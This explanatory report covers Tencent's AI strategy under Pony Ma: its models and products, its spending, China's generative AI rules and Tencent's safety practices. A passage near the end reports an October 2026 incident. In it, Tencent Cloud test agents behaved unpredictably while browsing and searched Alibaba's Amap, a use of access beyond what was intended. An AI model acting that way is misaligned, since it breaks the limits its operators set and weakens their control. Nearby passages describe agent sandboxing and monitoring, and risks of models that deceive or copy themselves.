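Ma addressed the staff again on 26 January 2026. He said that among Tencent's businesses "the only one currently worth significant investment and spending is AI", Sun reports. He admitted that Tencent had been slow, and said the company had recognised during the previous year's changes that its AI infrastructure was a weak spot. Capital expenditure had barely grown in 2025, which supports his account.

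Tencent's competitor Alibaba had connected its Qwen assistant to its shopping, payment and other services, and Ma then called this "commendable", according to Zheng (2026), in *Tencent’s Ma Praises Alibaba’s Qwen Integration, Pulls Up ByteDance’s Doubao Phone*. But he doubted that everybody would want an all-in-one package, and pointed out that not every service in it would be the best of its kind.

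He was much harsher about ByteDance, which had worked with the manufacturer ZTE on a phone whose built-in Doubao assistant could operate other apps, including WeChat. Ma said that recording people's screens and uploading them to the cloud was "extremely unsafe and irresponsible", and that Tencent firmly opposed it. His concern is reasonable, because an assistant that can see the screen can see private messages and payments. But Ma also had a commercial interest, because people who ask their phone's assistant to send messages and order dinner have less reason to open WeChat. Tencent had already restricted the Doubao phone's access to the app.

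Ma acknowledged that WeChat's adoption of AI "appears relatively slow" but said the app should follow its own character rather than rush to copy others. He said it would not have one central entrance for AI, and users would decide where and when to switch AI on. Allen Zhang, who led the team that created WeChat, told the meeting that with so many users it was never too late to invest.

Tencent was in more of a hurry with Yuanbao. The day before the speech, it announced that the app would give away 1 billion yuan in "red envelopes", the cash gifts given at Chinese New Year. WeChat had won users for its payment service the same way years earlier. Tencent was also testing a feature that lets an AI join group chats. Ma said the feature had been a top-secret project.

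In March 2026, Ma spoke to reporters about "raising lobsters", Chinese slang for running AI agents that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. He liked agents because they could bring AI into many settings instead of concentrating it in a chatbot. But the companies whose small applications run inside WeChat fear losing their customers to an agent that merely calls on their services. Ma said that a solution needed patience and "cannot be rushed out". He was thus still applying his 2023 argument about the light bulb to WeChat, though he had abandoned it for spending on models.

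At the shareholder meeting on 13 May 2026, someone asked Ma whether Tencent lagged in AI. He replied that a year earlier the company had thought it was aboard, but "later found out that the ship was leaking". Now it was "standing on the ship, but still can't sit down", and he wanted the ship to go faster, according to Zhang in *Tencent’s First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion*. Ma did not say what the leak was. The timing suggests he meant Tencent's own model and infrastructure, which still needed rebuilding a year earlier, when Yuanbao had just surged in popularity with DeepSeek's model. He then credited the reorganised team with that rebuilding and with its first product, Hy3 preview.

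### How good Hy3 and Hy4 are

Tencent released Hy3 preview in April 2026 and described it as the best model of its size, which leaves open whether larger models were better. The outside evidence was about its popularity. From 28 April, it processed more tokens than any other model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use models from many companies. Tencent had been offering it there for free, which would attract heavy use of almost any competent model. Lau said on 13 May that it had kept its lead after the free period ended, but that was only five days earlier. By then, 131 products inside Tencent were using it.

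Hy4 is a much more ambitious model. In August Tencent (2026) released a preview that has 770 billion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and can process more than a million tokens at a time. The finished version followed on 4 November and can also interpret images and operate a computer through its screen or typed commands. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reported that Tencent published the weights on 20 November under a licence that allows commercial use and modification.

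The testing company Vals AI gave Hy4 59.35% on its index of practical tasks, up from 53.21% for the August preview. Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026) reports that this put it 13th of 33 models and fourth among those with open weights, behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, all of them Chinese. Hy4 improved most on command-line tasks, where its score rose from about 8% to 39%. The new team was evidently making fast progress, but its model still trailed the best Chinese models and was further behind the best in the world.

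Hy4 did better in Tencent's own test, in which 213 finance professionals compared models on 579 tasks without knowing which was which. It came first with 3.04 points, ahead of the three models that beat it in the Vals test. DeepSeek's model was close behind with 2.97. Tencent had trained Hy4 specially for financial analysis and ran the test with its own financial technology division, so the result is a better guide to that use than to the model as a whole. Tencent also reported in its third-quarter results, published in November, that Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that covers user satisfaction as well as success at tasks.

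### Has Tencent caught up?

Tencent's critics had a strong case on user numbers when Ma gave his January speech. In December 2025, QuestMobile counted less than a seventh as many weekly users for Yuanbao as for Doubao. In March 2026, Tencent said Yuanbao had 18 million daily users. That suggests some growth, but a company's daily count is not directly comparable with a research firm's weekly one.

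Tencent has done better with agents. WorkBuddy, its agent for office work, had more than 10 million daily users by early November 2026, who consumed over 100 trillion tokens a day. On that basis Tencent calls it the most used AI product in China. That is around 10 million tokens per user per day, which is plausible for software that reads long documents and works through many steps, but it means WorkBuddy can lead in tokens with far fewer users than a chatbot. Revenue is a firmer sign of demand. According to 李 (2026), in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*, Lau said that WorkBuddy's latest week of sales, projected over a year, came to more than $500 million, over twice the revenue of the video-conferencing service Tencent Meeting.

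Ma's own remarks on the November results call were about the cloud business. He said its gross margin had improved because of WorkBuddy and because Tencent was allocating more computing power to outside customers, as rented GPUs and as access to models. Six months earlier, Mitchell had said Tencent was keeping its GPUs for itself. Cloud revenue rose by 35% in the quarter.

WeChat now also has an AI assistant, Xiaowei, which had 30 million daily users in November even though Tencent was still testing it with only part of the public. A single assistant of that size is hard to reconcile with Ma's promise of no central entrance for AI. But Tencent is linking it to the small applications and shops that other companies run inside WeChat, which would preserve some of the decentralisation he wanted.

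Tencent's new AI products, chiefly Yuanbao, WorkBuddy, Xiaowei, a coding assistant and its AI models, cost 18 billion yuan in 2025, and the company told investors to expect more than double that in 2026, according to KrASIA's *Tencent beats Q4 expectations, but rising AI costs weigh on outlook* (2026). These products reduced adjusted operating profit by about 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and by 15.2 billion in the third. Third-quarter adjusted operating profit fell by 6%, but would have grown by 8% without them.

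Yao responds to the criticism by saying that the contest has hardly begun. In June 2026 he compared AI with personal computers in the 1970s and said he did not expect ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Code to remain the only hugely successful applications. *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* (Deng, 2026) reported that he thought setbacks were normal at this stage, provided that a company was honest about its shortcomings and patient in correcting them. WorkBuddy supports his view, because Tencent found a large new market after losing the early competition in chatbots. His argument is weaker for the models themselves, because a company short of advanced chips can't catch up through patience alone.

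Tencent has also hedged by buying stakes in other AI companies. It was one of Moonshot's earliest backers, and in July 2026 it joined a $3 billion funding round for Kling AI, Kuaishou's video-generation business, then trimmed its long-held stake in Kuaishou itself. Deng (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek and chips*, sees these moves as part of a wider shift in Tencent's investments from older internet companies to makers of AI models and chips. If Moonshot's models keep beating Hy4, Tencent will share in the gains as an investor, but a minority stake would not give it control of Moonshot's technology or bring Moonshot's users to Yuanbao.

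## China's generative AI rules, what Ma has said about them and how Tencent has complied

Most of Tencent's AI products, including Yuanbao and the assistant in WeChat, are subject to the Interim Measures, which the Chinese government finalized in July 2023, when Tencent was still testing Hunyuan internally. Seven government bodies issued the measures together, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The measures aim to promote the "healthy development" of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest and people's legal rights, according to an unofficial translation, Digital Policy Alert's *China*.

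### Whom the Interim Measures cover and what they require

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an interface for other companies' software. Companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. Tencent's staff could therefore train Hunyuan and write code with it before the company had any clearance from the authorities.

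A provider is responsible for what its model produces, much as a publisher is. Content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion or separatism, damage the country's image, promote terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spread obscenity or harmful falsehoods. Providers must also prevent discrimination and respect privacy, reputation and intellectual property. A provider that finds illegal content must stop the model from generating it, remove it, correct the model (by further training, for example) and report to the authorities. This is harder than moderating a website, where deleting a post is usually enough, because a model can produce the same statement in many wordings.

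The Interim Measures require providers to use training data from lawful sources and to have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Providers must also take steps to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. If people annotate the data, the provider must give them clear rules and training, and check samples of their work. The measures forbid infringing other people's intellectual property but don't settle whether training on copyrighted work without permission is an infringement.

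The CAC's April 2023 draft was stricter than the final rules. It required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model can guarantee. The final rules only require a provider to take effective measures to make its output more accurate and reliable. Regulators can warn a provider, order it to correct faults or suspend its service, and other laws provide for heavier penalties.

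### How a model reaches the public

A security assessment and registration are compulsory only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that includes any chatbot open to the general public. The company tests its model and submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, which runs its own tests before the CAC in Beijing decides.

The national committee for cybersecurity standards set out the tests in detail in February 2024. A company should reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. It should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample should be acceptable. The model should also refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought not to answer. It should refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, some of which are about China's political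 system, history and culture. The limit on refusing harmless questions means that a company can't pass just by building a model that avoids politics altogether.

Tencent announced Hunyuan's registration in mid-September 2023, about a week after the model's debut. The CAC publishes the names of registered services but not their test results, so outsiders know that Hunyuan passed but not how well. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 services. Applications that only call a registered model follow a simpler local procedure and must show users which model they run on.

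### Labels and later rules

Rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, require two kinds of label. One is a notice people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and identifies the service that generated the content. Social platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when they find one. If it is missing, a platform must still mark content as possibly AI-generated when the person posting it says it is, and as suspected AI-generated when the platform detects other signs. No one may maliciously remove or forge a label.

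Under this system, Tencent has duties both as a generator of content, through Yuanbao, and as a distributor, through WeChat. When the rules took effect, WeChat told creators to declare AI-generated material when they published it. The system is weakest for content from models that people run on their own computers. A user can remove the metadata and fail to declare the content, and the platform then has to rely on detection software, which makes mistakes.

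An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical standards and monitoring risks. On 14 September 2026 the authorities published version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies risks and suggests responses but does not bind companies. The next day a foreign ministry spokesman responded to American executives' calls for a slowdown by saying China would keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", Yicai reported.

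The Interim Measures were written for services and fit open-weight models less well. Once Tencent has published a model's weights, it can't monitor how people use their copies or withdraw them. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that President Xi Jinping encouraged open source at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 but called for security and controllability in the same speech. Webster connects the speech with a principle Xi declared in 2014, that security rests on development and development in turn requires security. The Interim Measures also give the two equal emphasis, and Webster thinks Beijing has yet to decide how to balance them. Some of the policy analysts in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) expected tighter regulation soon as Chinese models caught up with the best in the world. Such a change would directly affect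 Tencent, which has published the weights of every Hy model it has released.

### What Ma and Lau have said

Ma's clearest statement on the dangers of AI since 2023 is in his preface to Tencent's second annual report on sustainable social value, published in August 2023, the month after the government completed the Interim Measures. He wrote that the new wave of technology might raise human well-being to a new stage but "could also inflict huge pain" through radical change, according to Dao Insights' *Tencent chief warns of “huge pain” ahead as AI advances*. He added that technology must be "people-centred", and that it would contribute to sustainable development only with broad consensus, collaboration and action.

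In 2018, Ma's example of harm was criminals using AI. The preface is about the process of change itself, which suggests social and economic disruption, though Ma did not say who would suffer or how. Dao Insights draws a parallel between his concerns and the new rules, and notes that other Chinese technology leaders had been quiet about the dangers. The parallel is loose, because the Interim Measures deal with illegal content, data and individual rights, and offer little to people who lose their jobs to automation.

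By the following spring Ma was more upbeat. In Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2023* (2024), he called digital technology and AI the company's core strength in achieving sustainable development, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. The report covers responsible AI in a chapter on digital rights, alongside privacy and data security.

Since then, Ma's best-known remarks to staff and shareholders have been about products, spending and competitors. He came closest to a regulatory argument in January 2026, when he attacked the AI phone from ByteDance, a rival of Tencent.

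Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has spoken about regulation more directly than Ma. In May 2023, when the Interim Measures were still a draft, he told analysts that AI needed regulation and that Beijing broadly supported innovation. The analysts wanted to know whether the rules would delay Tencent's products, so Lau had a reason to sound reassuring. The final text was milder than the draft, which supports Lau's view of Beijing, though it would be wrong to attribute that view to Ma.

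Pony Ma attended Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs in Beijing on 17 February 2025. The official account names six speakers, including the founders of Huawei, BYD and Xiaomi, but not Ma. Most observers took the meeting as a sign that the campaign against internet companies was over, and paid most attention to the presence of Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba. Baidu's shares fell sharply after its founder, Robin Li, did not appear, so investors evidently treated attendance as a sign of official favour. Pony Ma's presence is some evidence of Tencent's standing with the leadership, but it does not show what he thinks of the AI rules.

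### Tencent's voluntary commitments

Tencent was one of 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, that signed AI safety commitments in December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close links to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drew up the commitments. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety work and study the risks of advanced AI. No regulator enforces the commitments, and companies face no penalty for breaking them.

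Zhu Dianjun, a Tencent vice-president, described the company's precautions at a government-backed forum in September 2026. Tencent separates the computers that clean data, train models and run them, so that a leak in one does not expose the others. A firewall checks what users send to a model and what comes back. Tencent's agents work inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, and need separate permission for each tool. The company also keeps records of the agents' actions and checks add-ons from other companies.

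An incident the following month showed why such limits matter. AI agents linked to Tencent Cloud, which the company was using to test other developers' models, behaved unpredictably while browsing the web and searched Amap, a mapping service owned by Alibaba, for information. Tencent said its Hunyuan models were not involved and that an internal review had found no sign of deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised to control its agents' internet access more tightly and monitor them more closely. Tencent's explanation calls for some caution because the company investigated itself, but its promise implies that the existing controls were too loose.

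### What Tencent disclosed about Hy4

Tencent had a chance to put its commitments into practice with Hy4, a powerful model. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), the company filtered out training material on writing software exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It kept defensive material, such as how to find and repair flaws. A month earlier, Moonshot had limited the offensive cyber abilities of its newest model.

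This method makes sense for an open-weight model. Developers often train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Tencent also published Hy4's base model, the version from before most of that training, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026). Adding knowledge that a model never learned is harder than removing its refusals, although a determined user could still supply the missing material.

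Filtering does not remove hacking ability altogether, because finding a flaw to repair it is also a step toward exploiting it. Tencent said its own security staff had found no sign of a heightened risk that people would use Hy4 to break into software. Until outside testers have tried the model, it is safer to assume that Tencent reduced its hacking ability but did not eliminate it.

BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) reports that Tencent said Hy4's biological risk was far below the high-risk level because the model could not turn basic knowledge into workable laboratory instructions. This conclusion also came from Tencent's own tests, and Tencent wanted to release the model.

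On 20 November, Tencent published Hy4's weights together with a system card, as it had promised. 凤凰网 reports that the card covers the methods and results of the model's safety evaluations as well as its known risks, and that Tencent described this as its usual practice. Publishing the card went beyond the Interim Measures, which do not require one. But the public had already been able to use the model for 16 days. *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model* (Dotson, 2026) lists Yuanbao, WorkBuddy and several other services that offered it on the day of its launch. This delay matters less than releasing the weights without a card would have, because Tencent can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

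Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, warned at a science symposium that AI would soon reach a threshold in biology, where it would speed up drug discovery but also create risks of biological weapons and new pandemics, according to BigGo Finance. He urged all Chinese and open-source AI companies to take these dangers seriously, and thought biological abilities might be harder to manage than hacking. This was Yao's own view, and Ma's remarks on AI contain nothing so specific.

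Yao also defended open models, arguing that they can strengthen defences. That argument is stronger for software than for biology, because a company can repair a software flaw within days of finding it, while a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months to develop and distribute. Officials are starting to share Yao's concerns. China's disarmament ambassador told the United Nations in October that AI was making terrorist attacks easier. In early November, Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba helped draft a safety report for the World Internet Conference, a forum backed by the Chinese government. The report warned that AI's growing ability to design pathogens could endanger public health.

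### Ma's four questions and the rules

In 2018, Ma asked whether AI could be made knowable, controllable, usable and reliable. The government's national AI plan of July 2017 had already called for "safe, reliable and controllable" development, a phrase the foreign ministry was still using in 2026. Ma's use of "controllable" and "reliable" is therefore not evidence that he influenced the rules.

Ma's question about knowable AI was whether algorithms could become clear, transparent and explainable. China's rules require providers to make their services more transparent, say what they are for, and explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors, so officials learn more than users do. A 2021 privacy law also lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them. But no rule requires a company to explain why a chatbot gave a particular answer, and nobody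 can fully explain the answers of today's large models. The 2024 commitments add a general promise of openness, and Hy4's system card is an example of this.

Ma's question about controllability was partly about harm to individuals, which binding rules cover extensively, with duties on content, privacy and discrimination. Harm to humanity as a whole is mostly left to voluntary commitments and official guidance. The 2024 testing standard lists models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons as risks companies should watch, but it sets no test for them. Policymakers have since been preparing for a loss of control over AI, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Tencent's announcement of Hy4 concentrated on cybersecurity and biology. Tencent also used it to advertise progress in "recursive self-improvement",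 the use of a model to help develop other models, and this kind of work raises Ma's question about harm to humanity most sharply.

Ma also asked whether a specific person must answer for an AI's decisions. The Interim Measures make the provider, usually a company, responsible for content. The privacy law lets people reject an important decision made by a machine alone, so a human has to take part. Neither rule makes a specific person answer for the result. If every action of an agent were traceable, as Zhu demands, investigators could more easily find out what went wrong, but someone would still have to decide who was to blame.

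Wide access to AI and its benefits is the issue least covered by rules or commitments. The Interim Measures encourage innovation and the sharing of computing power, but they do not oblige companies to serve poor, old or disabled people, and the 2024 commitments are about safety. Tencent's efforts in this area are therefore company policy. Huanqiu reports that by the end of 2023 Tencent had applied for more than 80 patents on technology for disabled users and had adapted its core products for them. Tencent's open weights also let others use its models without paying for access.

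Ma wondered whether AI could repair its own flaws fast enough. The law makes companies responsible for such repairs. They must keep their services stable and retrain models that produce illegal content, but they only have to work to reduce ordinary mistakes. In Tencent's internal tests, Hy4 stated falsehoods in 7.2% of cases, down from 12.95% for the preview version. At that rate, people who rely on the model every day will still encounter many errors.

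### Why Ma says little about the rules

Ma may broadly agree with China's generative AI rules. In 2019 he asked for safety standards, data protection and industry self-regulation, and he has since got some of each. Tencent registered Hunyuan quickly and now discloses more about its models than the Interim Measures require. The rules have also done Tencent little visible harm. Its late start in chatbots and its shortage of chips had other causes.

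The other explanation is caution. In October 2020 Jack Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators, and within days the authorities stopped the share sale of his payments company, Ant. The subsequent campaign against internet companies gave every founder a reason to keep objections private, and Pony Ma sided with the regulators.

Caution explains Ma's lack of criticism better than his lack of comment, because he could safely have praised the rules. A simpler explanation for his saying so little may be that before 2023 he commented on regulation mainly as a deputy to the National People's Congress, and he had left by the time the CAC published its draft. Based on his 2019 proposals, he probably agrees with the general approach. The proposals are much weaker evidence of his views on the political controls on content, which he had not asked for and could hardly oppose in public.
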